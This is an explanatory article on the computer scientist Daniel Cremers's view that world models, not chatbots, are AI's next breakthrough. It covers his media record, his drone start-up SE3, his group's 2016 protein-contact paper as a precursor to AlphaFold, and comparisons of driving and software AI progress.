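# Daniel Cremers on the pace of AI progress and large language models in German media

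## Who Daniel Cremers is and where he has spoken about AI

Daniel Cremers (born 1971) is a German computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He is also one of the directors of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which TUM runs with Munich's other large university, LMU. *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026), a short MCML news item, summarises an interview with him. According to the summary, he holds that the next major breakthrough in artificial intelligence will be world models, not ChatGPT. A world model predicts how a physical scene will change, including in response to an action. For example, it might predict what a stack of boxes will do if a robot pulls out the lowest one.

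ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known example of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Its developers give it examples instead of writing the rules it follows, and a procedure adjusts the connections until the outputs are right. When the network has many layers of units, the method is called deep learning.

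Cremers works in computer vision, the field that gets computers to extract information such as shapes, distances and motion from images. Modern computer vision also relies on deep learning, so he comments on language models after years of working with the same basic technique on images.

### From flat pictures to three dimensions

Cremers studied physics and mathematics, received his doctorate in computer science at Mannheim in 2002, and worked in Los Angeles, Princeton and Bonn before TUM appointed him to a chair in 2009. In 2016 he won the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, the biggest award in German academia. His research aims to teach machines to analyse and interpret image data, according to TUM's profile *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*.

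Much of that work is about recovering depth from flat images. When two photographs are taken from slightly different places, near objects shift more between them than distant ones. Given the camera positions, a program can match points between the pictures and calculate their distances. This is harder with a moving camera, because the program has to work out the camera's path and the shape of the scene at the same time. Roboticists call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. LSD-SLAM, a 2014 paper by Jakob Engel, Thomas Schöps and Cremers, did it with a single camera and is one of the key publications on the TUM profile. Ten years later his group reported precise 3D reconstructions from only two cameras, where earlier methods had needed many hundreds of perspectives, according to MCML's *Daniel Cremers About His New Method to Create Precise 3D Reconstructions* (2024).

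A related problem is estimating optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two successive video frames. For a long time, researchers computed it by solving an optimisation problem for each pair of images, with equations they had worked out by hand. FlowNet, a 2015 paper by Alexey Dosovitskiy, Philipp Fischer and colleagues, including Cremers, instead used a neural network that had learned from examples to estimate the motion from the two frames. Cremers's own speciality included the older mathematics, so he saw first-hand how deep learning was displacing it.

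The group still works mainly on space and motion. The 2026 papers listed on MCML's *Research Group Daniel Cremers* page are mostly about reconstructing scenes, tracking moving objects and locating cameras, and several use aerial images. Language models rarely appear in the titles. Cremers is therefore an authority on deep learning as a method, but closer to a well-informed researcher from a neighbouring field when he discusses large language models.

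### SE3 and his commercial interest

Cremers also has a business interest in the question. He co-founded SE3 (until recently SE3 Labs), a Munich company that makes "spatial AI" for drones and other unmanned vehicles. MCML announced on 13 November 2026 that SE3 had raised $30 million. *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones* (Kahn, 2026) lists him as chief science officer. The other founders, Lukas Köstler and Simon Klenk, were doctoral students in his laboratory; he and Köstler had met at a climbing gym, according to TUM's *How autonomous systems learn to understand their environment* (2026). Before SE3, Cremers co-founded several other companies, most recently Artisense, according to an older version of his TUM chair's page, *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*.

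SE3's customers are military for now. The company has contracts with the German armed forces, and its technology is already used in Ukraine. Kahn describes a system in which drones and ground vehicles send in video and sensor readings, which classical computer vision algorithms condense into a 3D map and a database of labelled objects. A language model sits on top of these, and a soldier can ask it in ordinary words for a route that stays out of the enemy's sight. The model then calls a conventional planning program to calculate the route. Köstler told Kahn that giving the raw data straight to the language model "wouldn't work at all". He described the most basic function, letting a drone find its position without GPS, as very robust, while the software for commanding a whole fleet still needs another year or two of development.

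SE3's sales pitch is close to what Cremers says in public. As Stanciuc (2026) summarizes it in *Munich's SE3 raises $30M to give Europe's drones spatial intelligence*, AI can automate large parts of knowledge work but still struggles to understand three dimensions. TUM's press release of 6 July 2026 on the company opens with the same contrast and mentions ChatGPT. MCML's notice on the Everlast AI interview, published on 27 May, some weeks before SE3 came out of stealth, did not mention the company, so someone who read only the notice could not have known that Cremers was building a business on the 3D AI breakthrough he predicted.

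None of this makes the claim a sales line. Cremers was publishing on 3D reconstruction long before SE3 existed, so it seems likelier that the company grew out of the conviction than the other way round. The incentive is also narrower than it first looks. Customers can plug their preferred language model into SE3's system, which means the company gains when language models improve. It would lose if they learned to make sense of terrain and sensor data without its software, and that is the one development Cremers's public position counts against. (A 3D map of what is there now is also not yet a world model in the strict sense, which has to predict what comes next.)

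### The public record, 2022 to 2026

Cremers has appeared in public fairly often, but seldom in the press. The occasions on which he spoke about AI in general, or about language models, run as follows:

- August 2022, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the Munich daily: a joint interview with his fellow MCML director Bernd Bischl, under the German title "Wie Computer denken" ("How computers think"). MCML (2022) announced it in a notice without quotations.
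- Probably late 2022, to judge by the news items in the same episode: *MCML*, a 58-minute podcast with the centre's three directors, from a German show that had just started an English edition. The subjects were research priorities, the contest for talent and the role of the technology companies.
- 25 October 2023, Deutsches Museum, Munich: a public lecture in German on the past and future of AI. MCML (2023) links to a recording on YouTube and gives a summary, in which self-driving cars and 3D vision take up most of the room.
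- February 2024, *Der Griesbauer*, the YouTube channel of Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences: a conversation about intelligence, free will and emotions, among other things. MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024) lists topics only.
- Summer 2024, Munich AI Day: a panel on the future of AI, with Bavaria's science minister Markus Blume and Tina Klüwer of the federal research ministry. Rinner (2024) reported on it for LMU.
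- November 2024, TUM Talk for Mid-Sized Businesses: a talk on what digital technology can do for such firms. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at TUM Talk for Mid-Sized Businesses* (2024) has one sentence of his in quotation marks, in English.
- 13 November 2024, TUM's Institute for Advanced Study: an online talk with an English title, on the breakthrough of deep networks and that year's Nobel Prizes. TUM-IAS (2024) offers the recording and an abstract.
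- December 2024, TUM News, the university's own news service: an interview, from which MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024) quotes two sentences in English.
- 4 December 2025, Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts, Munich: a lecture with a German title, on truth and deception in AI. The academy's page for the series, *Die Wahrheit der Kunst in Zeiten der Täuschung*, has a short German text on the subject with the initials "D.C."
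- May 2026, Everlast AI: the interview about world models, in MCML's paraphrase.
- July 2026, TUM press release on SE3: one direct quotation about the company's technology.

The *Süddeutsche* interview is the only one of these with a general newspaper and the only dated one from before ChatGPT, but it is a weak baseline for what came later. An earlier version of the notice, MCML (2022), has a German summary that reads like the newspaper's own introduction. It says the federal government is putting millions of euros into the centre, which should help people detect cancer, predict storms of outrage online and understand climate change. It does not mention language models. The focus on public money and useful applications of pattern recognition fits the summer of 2022, but the summary is about the centre, and nothing in it can be attributed to Cremers rather than to Bischl.

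Later press coverage was about his company, SE3 Labs. MCML announced two articles in July 2026. *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in Handelsblatt* (2026) describes an article in the business daily about SE3's spatial technology for drones and other autonomous systems. *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in the New York Times* (2026) describes an article about start-ups in Germany's defence sector, with SE3 as one example. Neither notice mentions an interview with him on AI in general.

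MCML's list of media appearances from 2020 to November 2025 has two entries tagged with Cremers's name, the *Süddeutsche* interview and the Griesbauer talk. Björn Ommer, whose LMU group developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, has more than a dozen. The list is incomplete (MCML filed the TUM News interview under research, not media), but omissions like that can't explain so large a difference. When the resignation of an Anthropic researcher set off a debate about AI risk in September 2026, the appearances MCML recorded were again Ommer's, in *Handelsblatt* and on the news channel n-tv. Cremers is a prominent scientist who sometimes talks about AI in public, but he is not a regular commentator on chatbots in the German press.

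Cremers's own words, where MCML, TUM or the academy printed them, are mostly mild. He told TUM News that "the goal of AI is to make our lives easier" and that he hoped above all for help with routine tasks. He told the mid-sized firms that the certainty that everything can still be improved drives scientists and companies alike. In the TUM press release, he said that SE3's technology should "truly understand the three-dimensional world". The academy text is sharper and includes the question of who still decides what is true once algorithms begin to imagine things themselves. None of these statements is about the pace of AI progress or the limits of language models.

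Cremers's claim about world models is available here only in MCML's paraphrase. The gist is probably right, because the centre has every reason to present its director well and no obvious reason to invent an opinion for him. The wording is less reliable. "Not ChatGPT, but World Models" sounds like a video title, and a title leaves out the qualifications a professor would normally add in an hour of talk. MCML describes Everlast AI only as a "tech channel" and does not name its owner, which is too little information to count the interview as independent journalism.

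## What he says language models lack, and the case for world models

In the Everlast AI interview of May 2026, Cremers linked AI's future to systems that can understand the three-dimensional physical world and predict what will happen in it. He said robotics and autonomous driving need such systems. MCML's notice paraphrases his conclusion without giving the reasoning. According to the notice, he also said his team had anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, years before DeepMind. The example suits his argument because AlphaFold is a famous AI success that has little to do with chatbots, but the notice cites no paper to support his claim.

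The bluntest statement about what language models lack comes from the university press office, not from Cremers. TUM's *Startup SE3 Labs develops spatial AI* (2026) says that ChatGPT and similar systems reach their limits in the physical world because they understand spaces and changes in their surroundings only to a limited degree. Cremers's quotation there is about SE3's product, which is meant to capture how objects, buildings, streets and terrain relate to one another in space. By that standard, a system understands a street if it has the geometry right. Only MCML's summary attributes to him the further demand that a system predict what will happen in the street.

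MCML (2024) reports no position that Cremers took on intelligence, free will or emotions in his conversation with Josef Griesbauer, the natural place to look for his view of machine intelligence. The arguments for world models have to come from other researchers who have made them in more detail.

### Two kinds of prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training it learns a probability distribution:

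p(next token | earlier tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". To produce text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and starts again. A world model learns a different distribution:

p(next state | current state, action)

A state describes the scene at one moment, for example by positions and speeds. An action is something the system itself can do. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the Paris start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, sees the point of a world model as allowing an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

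Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A pedestrian 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side is walking towards the car's path at 1.5 m/s. Both will reach the point where their paths cross in 2 seconds (20/10 for the car, 3/1.5 for the pedestrian), so they will collide unless the car brakes. If it immediately brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m, which is 10 m before that point.

A world model has to produce this as a series of states. Three numbers are enough to describe each state in this example: the car's distance from the crossing point, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's distance from the car's path.

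| Time | No braking | Braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m, 10 m/s, 3 m | 20 m, 10 m/s, 3 m |
| 1 s | 10 m, 10 m/s, 1.5 m | 12.5 m, 5 m/s, 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 0 m, 10 m/s, 0 m | 10 m, 0 m/s, 0 m |

To learn the difference between the two columns, the model needs recordings of many drives that include what the driver did with the pedals. A planning program can then test both actions in the model and choose the one without a collision. In practice, the model would predict a range of possible futures, since the pedestrian might stop at the kerb or start to run.

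A language model can also get this case right by predicting text. Given the description above up to the words "they will meet after", it has to give a high probability to the token "2". Its training text contains many solved physics problems, from which it can learn to divide 20 by 10, and it can write out the intermediate steps. But here the description supplies the numbers, whereas on a real street the system must quickly estimate them from camera images. A car that starts braking after one second stops exactly at the crossing point, but if it waits half a second longer, it gets there at about 7 m/s, just as the pedestrian steps into its path.

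Writing states and actions as tokens makes the second formula a special case of the first, so comparing the formulas can't settle the dispute. The answer depends on what the models learn from, and on whether tokens can represent a street or a coffee cup without losing the information needed to act.

### The case for world models

In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Woods (2026) interviews Vincent Sitzmann, an MIT computer scientist who thinks language is "the wrong language for embodied intelligence". He argues that text comes in separate pieces, while video and movement are continuous. Researchers tried early on to adapt language models to physical tasks, which he says "kind of worked, but not really".

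Having a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predict pixels instead of words does not help either, because the images soon dissolve into noise. Sitzmann's group developed a training method called Diffusion Forcing to solve this. It combines next-token prediction with the technique of video generators that work on a whole sequence at once, so the model can keep adding frames without becoming unstable. The start-up Decart built on the method to make a playable imitation of Minecraft. Its network starts from a single image and generates what the player sees next, without anyone having programmed the game world.

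Other supporters of world models compare what the two kinds of model have to learn. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, used the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the shape of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup. Hebert considers this much more complex than predicting the next word. In a lecture quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, LeCun said that language systems fool people into thinking they are smart, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

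LeCun and Li have each raised roughly $1 billion for companies that develop world models, so they have an even larger stake in the idea than Cremers has with SE3. Their support alone is weaker evidence than experiments, which exist for both halves of the argument.

One half of the case for world models is that they help a system act. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2018 that an AI should first learn a simulated version of its environment and then train inside it. DreamerV3, an agent described in *Nature* in April 2025, learns such a model and improves its behaviour by "imagining" future scenarios, according to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*.

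The evidence is weaker for the other half of the case, that existing models can't do the job. The same article cites a 2025 benchmark on which vision-language models, which process both images and text, showed "near-random accuracy when distinguishing motion trajectories". They did little better than guessing when they had to tell one path of movement from another. That would rule them out for the car, which has to work out whether the pedestrian is walking towards the road or along it. But a result from 2025 is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. A researcher sceptical of grand claims about language models, quoted in a press release from the Max-Planck-Institut für Biologische Kybernetik (2026) in Tübingen, remarked that AI regularly solves the existing tests of understanding after about two years.

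The Munich roboticist Angela Schöllig makes a similar point. MCML's *Angela Schöllig Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026), published one day after the centre's notice on Cremers's interview, says the newspaper asked her whether language models had reached a dead end. She explored why AI excels at complex cognitive tasks but lacks an intuitive understanding of the physical world. Both notices are paraphrases from the same office, so the similar wording may be partly due to whoever wrote them.

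### Which world model?

Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" and sorts the systems given that name into three groups. Renderers produce worlds that look good. Simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world faithfully enough to serve as a training ground. Planners predict what a robot should do. MCML's notice does not specify which of these Cremers meant.

The kind of world model matters because one version would make much of Cremers's own research unnecessary. Sitzmann believes that computer vision "as we know it" is about to go away. He thinks the field is still wasting effort on separate tasks, including 3D reconstruction, the speciality of Cremers's group. Sitzmann's kind of world model learns from video and skips intermediate steps such as building a map, while SE3's system starts by building one. Two researchers can therefore agree that world models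 come next but disagree about whether anyone will still need 3D reconstruction.

For now, the weaknesses of the video approach are an argument for the map. Sitzmann describes a "goldfish problem" in the Minecraft imitation, where a player could look at a mountain, turn away and turn back to find that it had vanished or changed shape. The equivalent in traffic would be a pedestrian who disappears from the model when walking behind a parked van. Scientific American describes a similar fault in generated video, where a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar. It also reports on TeleWorld, a system that guides the video generator with a continuously updated model of the scene in three dimensions plus time. Its developers argue that this makes videos more stable. Cremers's field has been doing something close to this for years. Sitzmann agrees that the models need a consistent internal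 map, but expects new network designs to provide it.

Another problem, Sitzmann says, is that "pixels don't control a robot". His group's Large Video Planner takes a picture of a desk and an instruction to pick up a mug, and generates a video of a hand doing so. Software then tracks the simulated hand, and the robot copies its path. Sitzmann regards this as only a first step. Computing costs are also an obstacle. The start-up Odyssey needs one Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each user of its Odyssey 2 model, according to Goldman. The self-driving car company Waymo nonetheless released a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 in February 2026, according to a post in Starling Lab's *Spatial Digest*.

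### Do language models already have one?

The obvious objection to Cremers's contrast is that it may be out of date, since developers now train the models behind chatbots on images and video as well as text. A network trained to predict the next token in many descriptions of the world may also do this best by forming an internal model of what they describe. If a language model solves the car problem for any speed and distance, including combinations absent from its training data, it has learned something equivalent to the equations, regardless of where in the network that is stored.

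Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, holds a version of this view. She told Scientific American that "the LLM [large language model] already has a very good world model" and that researchers just don't understand how it works. But she also says that a language model does not take in a continuous stream of images and update its understanding as it goes, and she thinks artificial general intelligence, AI with humanlike breadth, is impossible until someone solves this. She expects the language model to serve as the interface, with a more explicit world model underneath to supply memory of space and time. SE3's software is structured similarly, so Cremers would probably agree with most of this.

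Björn Ommer of LMU defended language models a week before MCML's notice on the Everlast AI interview. Lüber (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, asked him whether chatbots were still "stochastic parrots" that simply guess the next word. Ommer found this too simplistic, like saying that playing the piano only takes pressing the right keys at the right time. He has observed "a certain degree of emergence" in image and language models: with more context, they give more differentiated answers and make connections, which he considers more than parroting. He also expects video models to become particularly important, because they give AI access to visual reality and are the basis for robotics. This forecast is much the same as Cremers's, but it does not depend on language models being at a dead end.

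Volker Tresp, who teaches machine learning at LMU, considers it undecided whether language models can form detailed mental models like those people have, or ever will. In *AI research*, an undated interview from 2025 or later with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, he describes a person imagining a bouncing ball with an implicit grasp of the physics. He also describes a car mechanic, who has a mental model of a car and can search for a fault in a targeted way. The mechanic seems the more useful test. Repair manuals are text, and if a language model reliably traced faults that no manual describes, that would be good evidence that it had formed an internal model without physical experience of cars.

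Tresp is more definite about robots. He says developers increasingly use generative models for high-level tasks such as voice control and mission planning, while classical or hybrid systems still lead where control is time-critical. The emergency braking in the example is time-critical.

Three more German researchers spoke at a press briefing on the safety of language models on 25 August 2026, and some of their answers bear on this dispute. In Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the briefing, Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt describes an old AI puzzle, that of listing all the conditions under which a car starts. The list keeps growing because there is always another exception. Kersting says this difficulty is behind the current wish for world models and for letting systems act in the real world, which is the best simulator of itself that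 anyone knows.

Kersting also pointed out that existing systems can explain how to bake a pizza but can't bake one, because they have no oven. He was talking about dangerous knowledge, but the point also applies to Hebert's mug. A chatbot can't pick it up partly because it has no hand, which is easy to mistake for a lack of understanding. To tell the two apart, researchers can connect a language model to a robot and see how it does. Sitzmann's verdict on the early attempts is the best evidence in these sources that the models lacked more than a hand, though they were much weaker than today's.

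At the same briefing, Anne Lauscher of the University of Hamburg said that a language model is only the core of an agent, a larger system that developers equip with tools. One of these tools could be a world model. The language model would give it a scene and a possible action, much as it might give a calculator a sum, and get a prediction back. A separate kind of model would still make the physical prediction, as Cremers expects, but the user might receive it through ChatGPT.

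### What success in mathematics proves

The strongest evidence for language models comes from mathematics. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group in Tübingen, told the August briefing that within about two years models had gone from being unable to do mathematics to having a very good grasp of it at university level. According to Science Media Center Germany's transcript, Kersting listed mathematics among the fields where AI systems already support researchers.

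This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only recombine phrases. The researcher at the Max-Planck-Institut für Biologische Kybernetik had said in May that language models haven't the faintest idea what they are doing, and was developing a new test of logical thinking that AI would probably need a while to master. Logical thinking now seems a poor example of what language models lack.

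It is unclear whether skill in mathematics helps with streets and coffee mugs, but Geiping gave the best reason to think it might. He credited the progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for solving them. According to Geiping, this produces a generic ability to understand a situation and solve the problem it contains, and the same models can now search computer systems for weaknesses for days or weeks. If the ability is that general, some of it should carry over to physical tasks.

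But mathematics is a favourable case. A mathematical problem is complete on the page, like the car example with all its numbers filled in. A computer can also check a formal proof, so a model can fail repeatedly in training without hurting anybody. Robots have no such automatic check. Woods says it is difficult to use rewards to teach a robot physical skills, the way a program can learn to win at chess, and Sitzmann says robotics has no equivalent of the curiosity that makes a toddler try things out.

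On this view, the progress in mathematics supports Cremers's case as much as it weakens it. Reinforcement learning has worked extremely well where attempts are easy to make and can be judged reliably, and a good world model would provide both conditions for physical action. Ha speaks of "hallucinated dreams" in which an agent can practise before it acts in the real world. Developers could run a car through the encounter with the pedestrian as often as they liked.

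The simulation has to be accurate, though. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² and learns that it can safely wait one second before braking. If the real brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car is still moving at about 4.5 m/s when it reaches the crossing point, with the pedestrian in front of it. Li doubts that robots can learn much from renderers, the most commercially viable world models today.

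## How fast AI is advancing and what he expects from it

Cremers has not attached a year or a probability to any of his published expectations, including his May 2026 statement that world models will be the next major breakthrough. According to MCML, his February 2024 conversation with Josef Griesbauer touched on the "potential future implications" of AI, but the notice contains no forecast. MCML's news list for May to November 2026 shows no later interview in which he could have added a date.

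Some researchers are more definite. The title of heise online's article on Google's world-model researchers, *Like 2021 with LLMs*, suggests that world models are now where language models were a year before ChatGPT. One of the researchers, Jack Parker-Holder, works on Genie 3, which generates a world in real time as the user moves through it. It still can't handle moving people, but he says he has "pretty good ideas for the next few steps". There is no evidence that Cremers shares this optimism.

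### AlphaFold and the 2016 paper

Cremers's most specific remark about timing is about the past. He claims that his team was years ahead of DeepMind with the ideas behind AlphaFold. He probably meant *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks*, a paper by Golkov, Skwark and colleagues on predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, presented at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016. The subject and date fit, Vladimir Golkov was at TUM, and Cremers is the last of the seven authors.

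A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Folding can bring two amino acids that are far apart on the chain into contact. If a mutation in one weakens the contact, a matching mutation in the other can restore it. The two positions therefore tend to change together as proteins evolve, and researchers can find such pairs by lining up the sequences of many related proteins.

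If position A touches both B and C, then B and C will seem correlated even if they never touch. An existing method called plmDCA dealt with this by fitting a statistical model to all pairs at once. For every pair of positions, it gives a table of 21 × 21 numbers, one for each combination of amino acids (20 kinds, plus a symbol for a gap). Researchers usually reduced each table to a single score, but Golkov and colleagues kept all 441 numbers.

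This turned the problem into one for computer vision. The tables form a square grid that a program can treat as a picture, except that each pixel has 441 values where a colour photograph has three. A protein of 150 amino acids gives 22,500 pixels and almost 10 million values. The group used a convolutional network, a type common in image analysis, which slides small filters across the picture:

1. The first layer condenses the 441 values at each pixel into 128 learned features.
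2. The second looks for patterns in windows of 7 × 7 pixels.
3. The third combines these, in windows of 9 × 9, into a map of how likely each pair is to be in contact.

The patterns matter because contacts come in groups. For example, two touching helices form a chequerboard pattern on the map. FlowNet, which Golkov also worked on, had done something similar for optical flow a year earlier.

The group used proteins from CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict unpublished protein structures. They trained the network on 231 proteins from two earlier rounds and tested it on 89 from the 2014 round. The table shows the share of predicted long-range contacts that were correct. These contacts are between amino acids at least 24 positions apart in the chain and are the most useful for working out a protein's shape. L is the number of amino acids in the protein.

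| Method | 10 most confident predictions | L most confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| plmDCA | 53.6% | 28.5% |
| MetaPSICOV, the best method in that round | 59.4% | 33.9% |
| Golkov and colleagues | 68.6% | 43.0% |

Since plmDCA and the new network started from the same data, the improvement came from using information that others had discarded. MetaPSICOV was still slightly more accurate on the most confident short-range contacts and on proteins with few known relatives. The group also tried describing each pixel in ways that ignored which amino acid was which, but the plain list of 441 numbers worked best.

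DeepMind's first AlphaFold came top in the hardest category of CASP in 2018. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that it also gave the full tables to a convolutional network, but predicted distances instead of contacts. This is a large step because many different shapes can have the same pairs touching, while a complete set of distances fixes the shape, apart from its mirror image. AlphaFold then bent a model of the chain until its distances matched the predicted ones. Its network had 220 blocks of layers and learned from about 29,000 proteins.

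AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, replaced most of the convolutions with attention, the central mechanism of language models. It also output the 3D coordinates directly (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

If this is the paper he meant, Cremers's claim is fair for one central idea of the first AlphaFold, which his group had published two years earlier. It is much weaker for AlphaFold 2, the version that solved protein structure prediction for most practical purposes.

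Other groups were working on this too. Also in 2016, Sheng Wang, Jinbo Xu and colleagues in Chicago released a much deeper convolutional network for predicting contacts. A little later, Liu, Palmedo and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of known structures, as described in *Enhancing Evolutionary Couplings with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. By the 2018 competition, all the top methods relied on deep convolutional networks, according to *Multiscale Graph Neural Networks for Protein Residue Contact Map Prediction* (2022).

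### From the idea to the breakthrough

In 2016, Golkov and colleagues called protein structure prediction "still largely unsolved", and four years later AlphaFold 2 had largely solved it. Those four years are not a reliable guide to how long world models will take, because people choose the starting point of such a count after they know which idea worked. Ha and Schmidhuber's proposal for world models is already eight years old.

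The case is more informative about resources. The Munich network was small, with roughly 460,000 adjustable weights in three layers, based on the dimensions in the paper. The group trained it on few proteins to imitate a real competition, and expected better results from a larger set. The only funder the group thanks is the Deutsche Telekom Foundation. DeepMind had Google's money, but AlphaFold 2 did not need a giant computer. DeepMind says training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The company's greater advantage was probably a large team (Jumper's paper has 34 authors) that could work on one problem for years and start again with a new design after winning.

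### Tesla and Waymo

In the Everlast AI interview, Cremers also discussed the competition between Tesla and Waymo. MCML does not report which company he thinks will win, or why.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar, detailed maps made in advance, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla can learn from what its customers' cars record, but its software has to infer distances.

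Two cameras measure distance less accurately the farther away an object is. If they sit half a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object shifts between their pictures by 1,000 × 0.5 / distance pixels, with the distance in metres. For a pedestrian 20 m away the shift is 25 pixels, and a mistake of one pixel puts the pedestrian at 20.8 m. At 100 m the shift is only 5 pixels, and the same mistake gives 125 m. Lidar times a pulse of light, which returns from 100 m after about two thirds of a microsecond, and its error stays at a few centimetres. This example overstates the problem for Tesla, whose networks have other clues such as the apparent size of a car, but it shows how much more precisely lidar measures distance.

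Cremers's own work does not clearly show which approach he prefers. According to MCML, his group's reconstructions from two cameras could significantly advance autonomous driving, and in June 2026 he and two doctoral researchers won a best paper award for work on detecting objects in 3D from several views. Both results support the case for cameras. SE3's software, however, builds a map, although it updates the map as it goes and does not depend on one made beforehand.

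Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee on board. Waymo's safety record is also better documented. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Tesla's long-running crash statistics mostly cover cars with a driver ready to take over, so they don't measure the same thing.

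Even Waymo's total mileage was too low to reveal much about deaths. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, close to the American rate, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. At the human rate, the chance of driving that far without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%. Better software does not shorten this test, which is one reason progress in self-driving cars looks slow compared with progress in chatbots.

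Simulation can help with the rare cases. According to heise online, Waymo uses Google's Genie to simulate scenes such as an elephant on the road or a tornado. Genie 3's trouble with moving people is a serious gap here, since pedestrians are the most important thing to include in a car's training.

### Routine tasks and the pace of progress

Cremers has a modest hope for AI in everyday life: that it will help with routine tasks. In MCML's excerpt from the December 2024 interview, he does not specify which tasks he means or when AI would do them. According to MCML, his talk to mid-sized companies a month earlier covered practical uses of AI in various industries. MCML's notice of the talk includes his general remark about the drive to improve things, but no advice that a company could follow.

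According to TUM, users of the 3D maps made by Cremers's company SE3 can ask how many parking spaces a district has or how many solar panels would fit on its roofs. Working this out is tedious for a person, and automating it requires both a language model to interpret the question and spatial software to find the answer.

The hope is already out of date for work done entirely on a computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR on 20 November 2026, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is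 comparable to a programming job that takes a specialist three days and is not routine.

However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, where trying again after a failure is about as easy as in mathematics, so the trend may not apply to robots. The time a person needs for a physical task is also a poor measure of how hard it is for a robot. Catching a ball takes a second, but it is much harder for robots than for people.

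The 50% standard is a further problem, because tasks such as braking for pedestrians require much higher reliability. Suppose a car drives 100 hours on average before a human has to step in, and the risk is the same at every moment. It then has a 50% chance of driving 69 hours without intervention. For a 99.9% chance, the trip can last only six minutes.

METR tried to extend the measure to driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software was growing by 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling in 20 months. At November's rate, the horizon for software tasks grows more than forty-fold in 20 months. The two estimates come from different years, and one company's cars don't represent all of robotics. The estimates still support Cremers's distinction between the two kinds of AI, at least in terms of speed. They don't show that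 the slower kind needs a new type of model, since better data or cheaper testing might also speed it up.

### What Germany should do

According to MCML's notice, Cremers "outlined what Germany must do to stay competitive in the global AI race" in the Everlast AI interview. The notice does not list his proposals.

The organisers' press release for the 2024 Munich AI Day panel, published by the science news service idw, mentions public acceptance of AI as one of the topics but does not quote Cremers. His fellow panellist Markus Blume said there that "the biggest risk with AI is not being there", and pointed to more than 130 additional AI professorships and Bavaria's own computing infrastructure. That is the Bavarian government's position and not necessarily Cremers's, although his centre benefits from it.

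The most relevant question in the podcast episode *MCML* was where core AI research should happen and how universities should deal with competition from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud business AWS. Cremers answered it alongside his fellow directors Thomas Seidl and Bernd Bischl, but their answers are not in the show notes. The conversation probably took place shortly before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, because the news section of the notes links to a German article about a lawsuit that Microsoft was expected to face over a programming AI, and the plaintiffs filed that suit on 3 November. The English edition may have followed later, however. If the date is right, the directors were discussing the power of the technology companies before most people had used a chatbot.

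The AlphaFold story is more relevant to their question than anything reported from these events. Researchers at German universities had one of the important ideas early, and DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, turned the approach into a working tool. Some researchers also moved to DeepMind. Golkov and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Olaf Ronneberger, then a computer scientist in Freiburg, who later joined the company and co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper.

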